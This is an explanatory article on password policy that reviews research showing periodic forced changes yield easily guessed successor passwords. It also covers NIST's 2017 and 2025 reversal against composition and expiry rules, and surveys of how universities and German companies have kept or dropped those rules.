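Requiring longer passwords works better than requiring a mix of character types. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2011 experiment in which people who had to mix character types chose more predictable passwords than people who only had to choose longer ones.

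NIST points out that fake login pages and malware that records keystrokes work equally well on simple and complex passwords, so rules about which characters a password must contain don't help against these attacks.

### Guessing the new password from the old one

Regular password changes are meant to lock out someone who has already stolen a password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large-scale test of whether they do. The researchers obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The university had made users choose a new password every three months, with at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

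The researchers cracked as many of the hashes as they could, which gave them 7,752 accounts with a known old password and at least one later password to guess. They then wrote a program that makes small changes to the old password, such as replacing "1" with "2", doubling an exclamation mark or moving the digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which changes to try first, and tested it on the rest.

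With a stolen hash of the new password, the program found the password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. A simpler version, suited to a login page, found it for 17% of accounts, using a little over four guesses on average when it succeeded. With a limit of five guesses, an attacker would have got into 13% of accounts.

Strong passwords gave less protection than one might expect. The program found the new password for 54% of the accounts with the weakest passwords and 40% of those with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard to invent a good password may be unwilling to invent another.

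The 41% may be too high for users in general, because the researchers had to leave out accounts whose passwords they couldn't crack. If the program would have failed on all of those, the overall figure would be about 31%. But the program tried only fairly simple changes, and a better one would find more.

Expiry still kept this attacker out of 59% of the accounts, but it acts late. A thief who steals a password at a random point in a 90-day cycle has an average of 45 days before it changes. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study by the security company Agari in which attackers used half of the stolen logins within 12 hours.

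It is less clear that regular changes make people choose weaker passwords. NIST gave this as a reason for dropping the requirement, but a 2018 survey found that people's new passwords were usually about as secure as their old ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't settle the question because they had no similar accounts with non-expiring passwords to compare.

### NIST reverses its advice

NIST changed its position in 2017, and in 2025 it turned its advice against the old rule into a prohibition. Apthorpe and colleagues quote the 2017 wording, and Drupal, a project that makes software for building websites, reproduces the current text:

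| Version | Mixing character types | Regular changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sites "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules" | They "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)" |
| 2025 | Sites "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" | They "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically" |

In NIST's language, "should not" discourages a practice, while "shall not" forbids it as a condition of complying with the standard. Both versions require organisations to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

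The 2025 document is part of SP 800-63-4, the fourth revision of NIST's guidelines (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, 2025). It replaces the old rule with longer passwords, a list of forbidden common ones, limits on guessing and safer storage of hashes. The site's engineers, rather than its users, do most of this work. The forbidden list doesn't have to be huge, because it is mainly meant to exclude the few passwords an attacker would try before the site blocks him.

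NIST's 2017 text largely followed British guidance from 2015, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, dropped its advice to change passwords regularly in 2020.

### Why many organisations kept the old rule

Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published password policies of 135 American and Canadian universities and colleges, most recently in May 2025. They found that 27% still required everyone to change passwords regularly, and another 10% required it of some people. Mixed character types were required for everyone at 46% and for some people at another 10%. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, whose old accounts Zhang and colleagues had studied, still required everyone to change passwords regularly.

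Published policies may differ from what the computers enforce, but some institutions had clearly kept regular password changes on purpose. One explained why it was introducing them when they were no longer considered best practice, saying it had decided on an interval longer than 90 days but shorter than "never".

The rule declined faster in Germany. Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies through the BSI's newsletter before and after the BSI changed its advice. The share that mentioned regular password changes when describing their policy fell from 72% in 2019 to 35% in 2023. The true figure for 2023 was probably nearer 45%, because some companies mentioned the practice only when asked directly. The share requiring a change every 90 days fell from 33% to 6%. Companies that don't read a cybersecurity newsletter may well have been slower to drop the rule.

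Audits and outside requirements explain part of the delay. Of the 36 respondents who gave reasons in 2023, five cited official requirements, such as rules for handling classified data, and three cited customers. Four said their chief executive or internal policies required regular password changes. One respondent, whose company was abandoning the practice, wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." The payment card industry's security standard also still called for regular changes at the time.

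An auditor can confirm in a minute that a system demands a new password every 90 days. It takes much longer to find out whether employees choose hard-to-guess passwords, or whether anyone would notice a stolen one. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* raises the similar possibility that organisations may want to be seen enforcing strong security. But audits can also spread new advice. German companies can use the BSI's rules to earn a security certificate, which involves yearly audits.

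The most common reason in the German survey, given by 17 of the 36, was that regular changes improved security. A quarter of respondents in 2020 also didn't know that the BSI had changed its advice eight months earlier, although they subscribed to its newsletter. Cost is a poor explanation, since dropping the rule saves time for users and support staff.

### When a forced change makes sense

A forced change is most useful after a known breach. Once a thief has the password, its strength no longer matters, and the site has to require a new one or a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Advising users to change it isn't enough, because they don't always comply (*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, 2024).

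The North Carolina findings also apply when someone changes a stolen password. Replacing "Password1!" with "Password2!" barely slows the thief down. A site could reject passwords too similar to the old one, but Zhang and colleagues advise against using their own program for this, because it would be hard to explain to users what they had done wrong. A password manager avoids the problem by generating and storing a random password.

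The best argument for regular password changes is that a company may never learn of a breach. The BSI therefore still allows them where a company cannot detect stolen passwords. Of the 66 German respondents who described their checks in 2023, 25 said their company had no technical means of detecting stolen passwords, often because it lacked the time, money or staff.

For such a company, regular password changes might eventually shut out an intruder who relies on one stolen password and doesn't guess the next. They do little against an intruder who copies the files on the first day or sets up another way in. A company with money for only one improvement would probably do better to require a second proof of identity, which can stop a thief the first time he tries the password.
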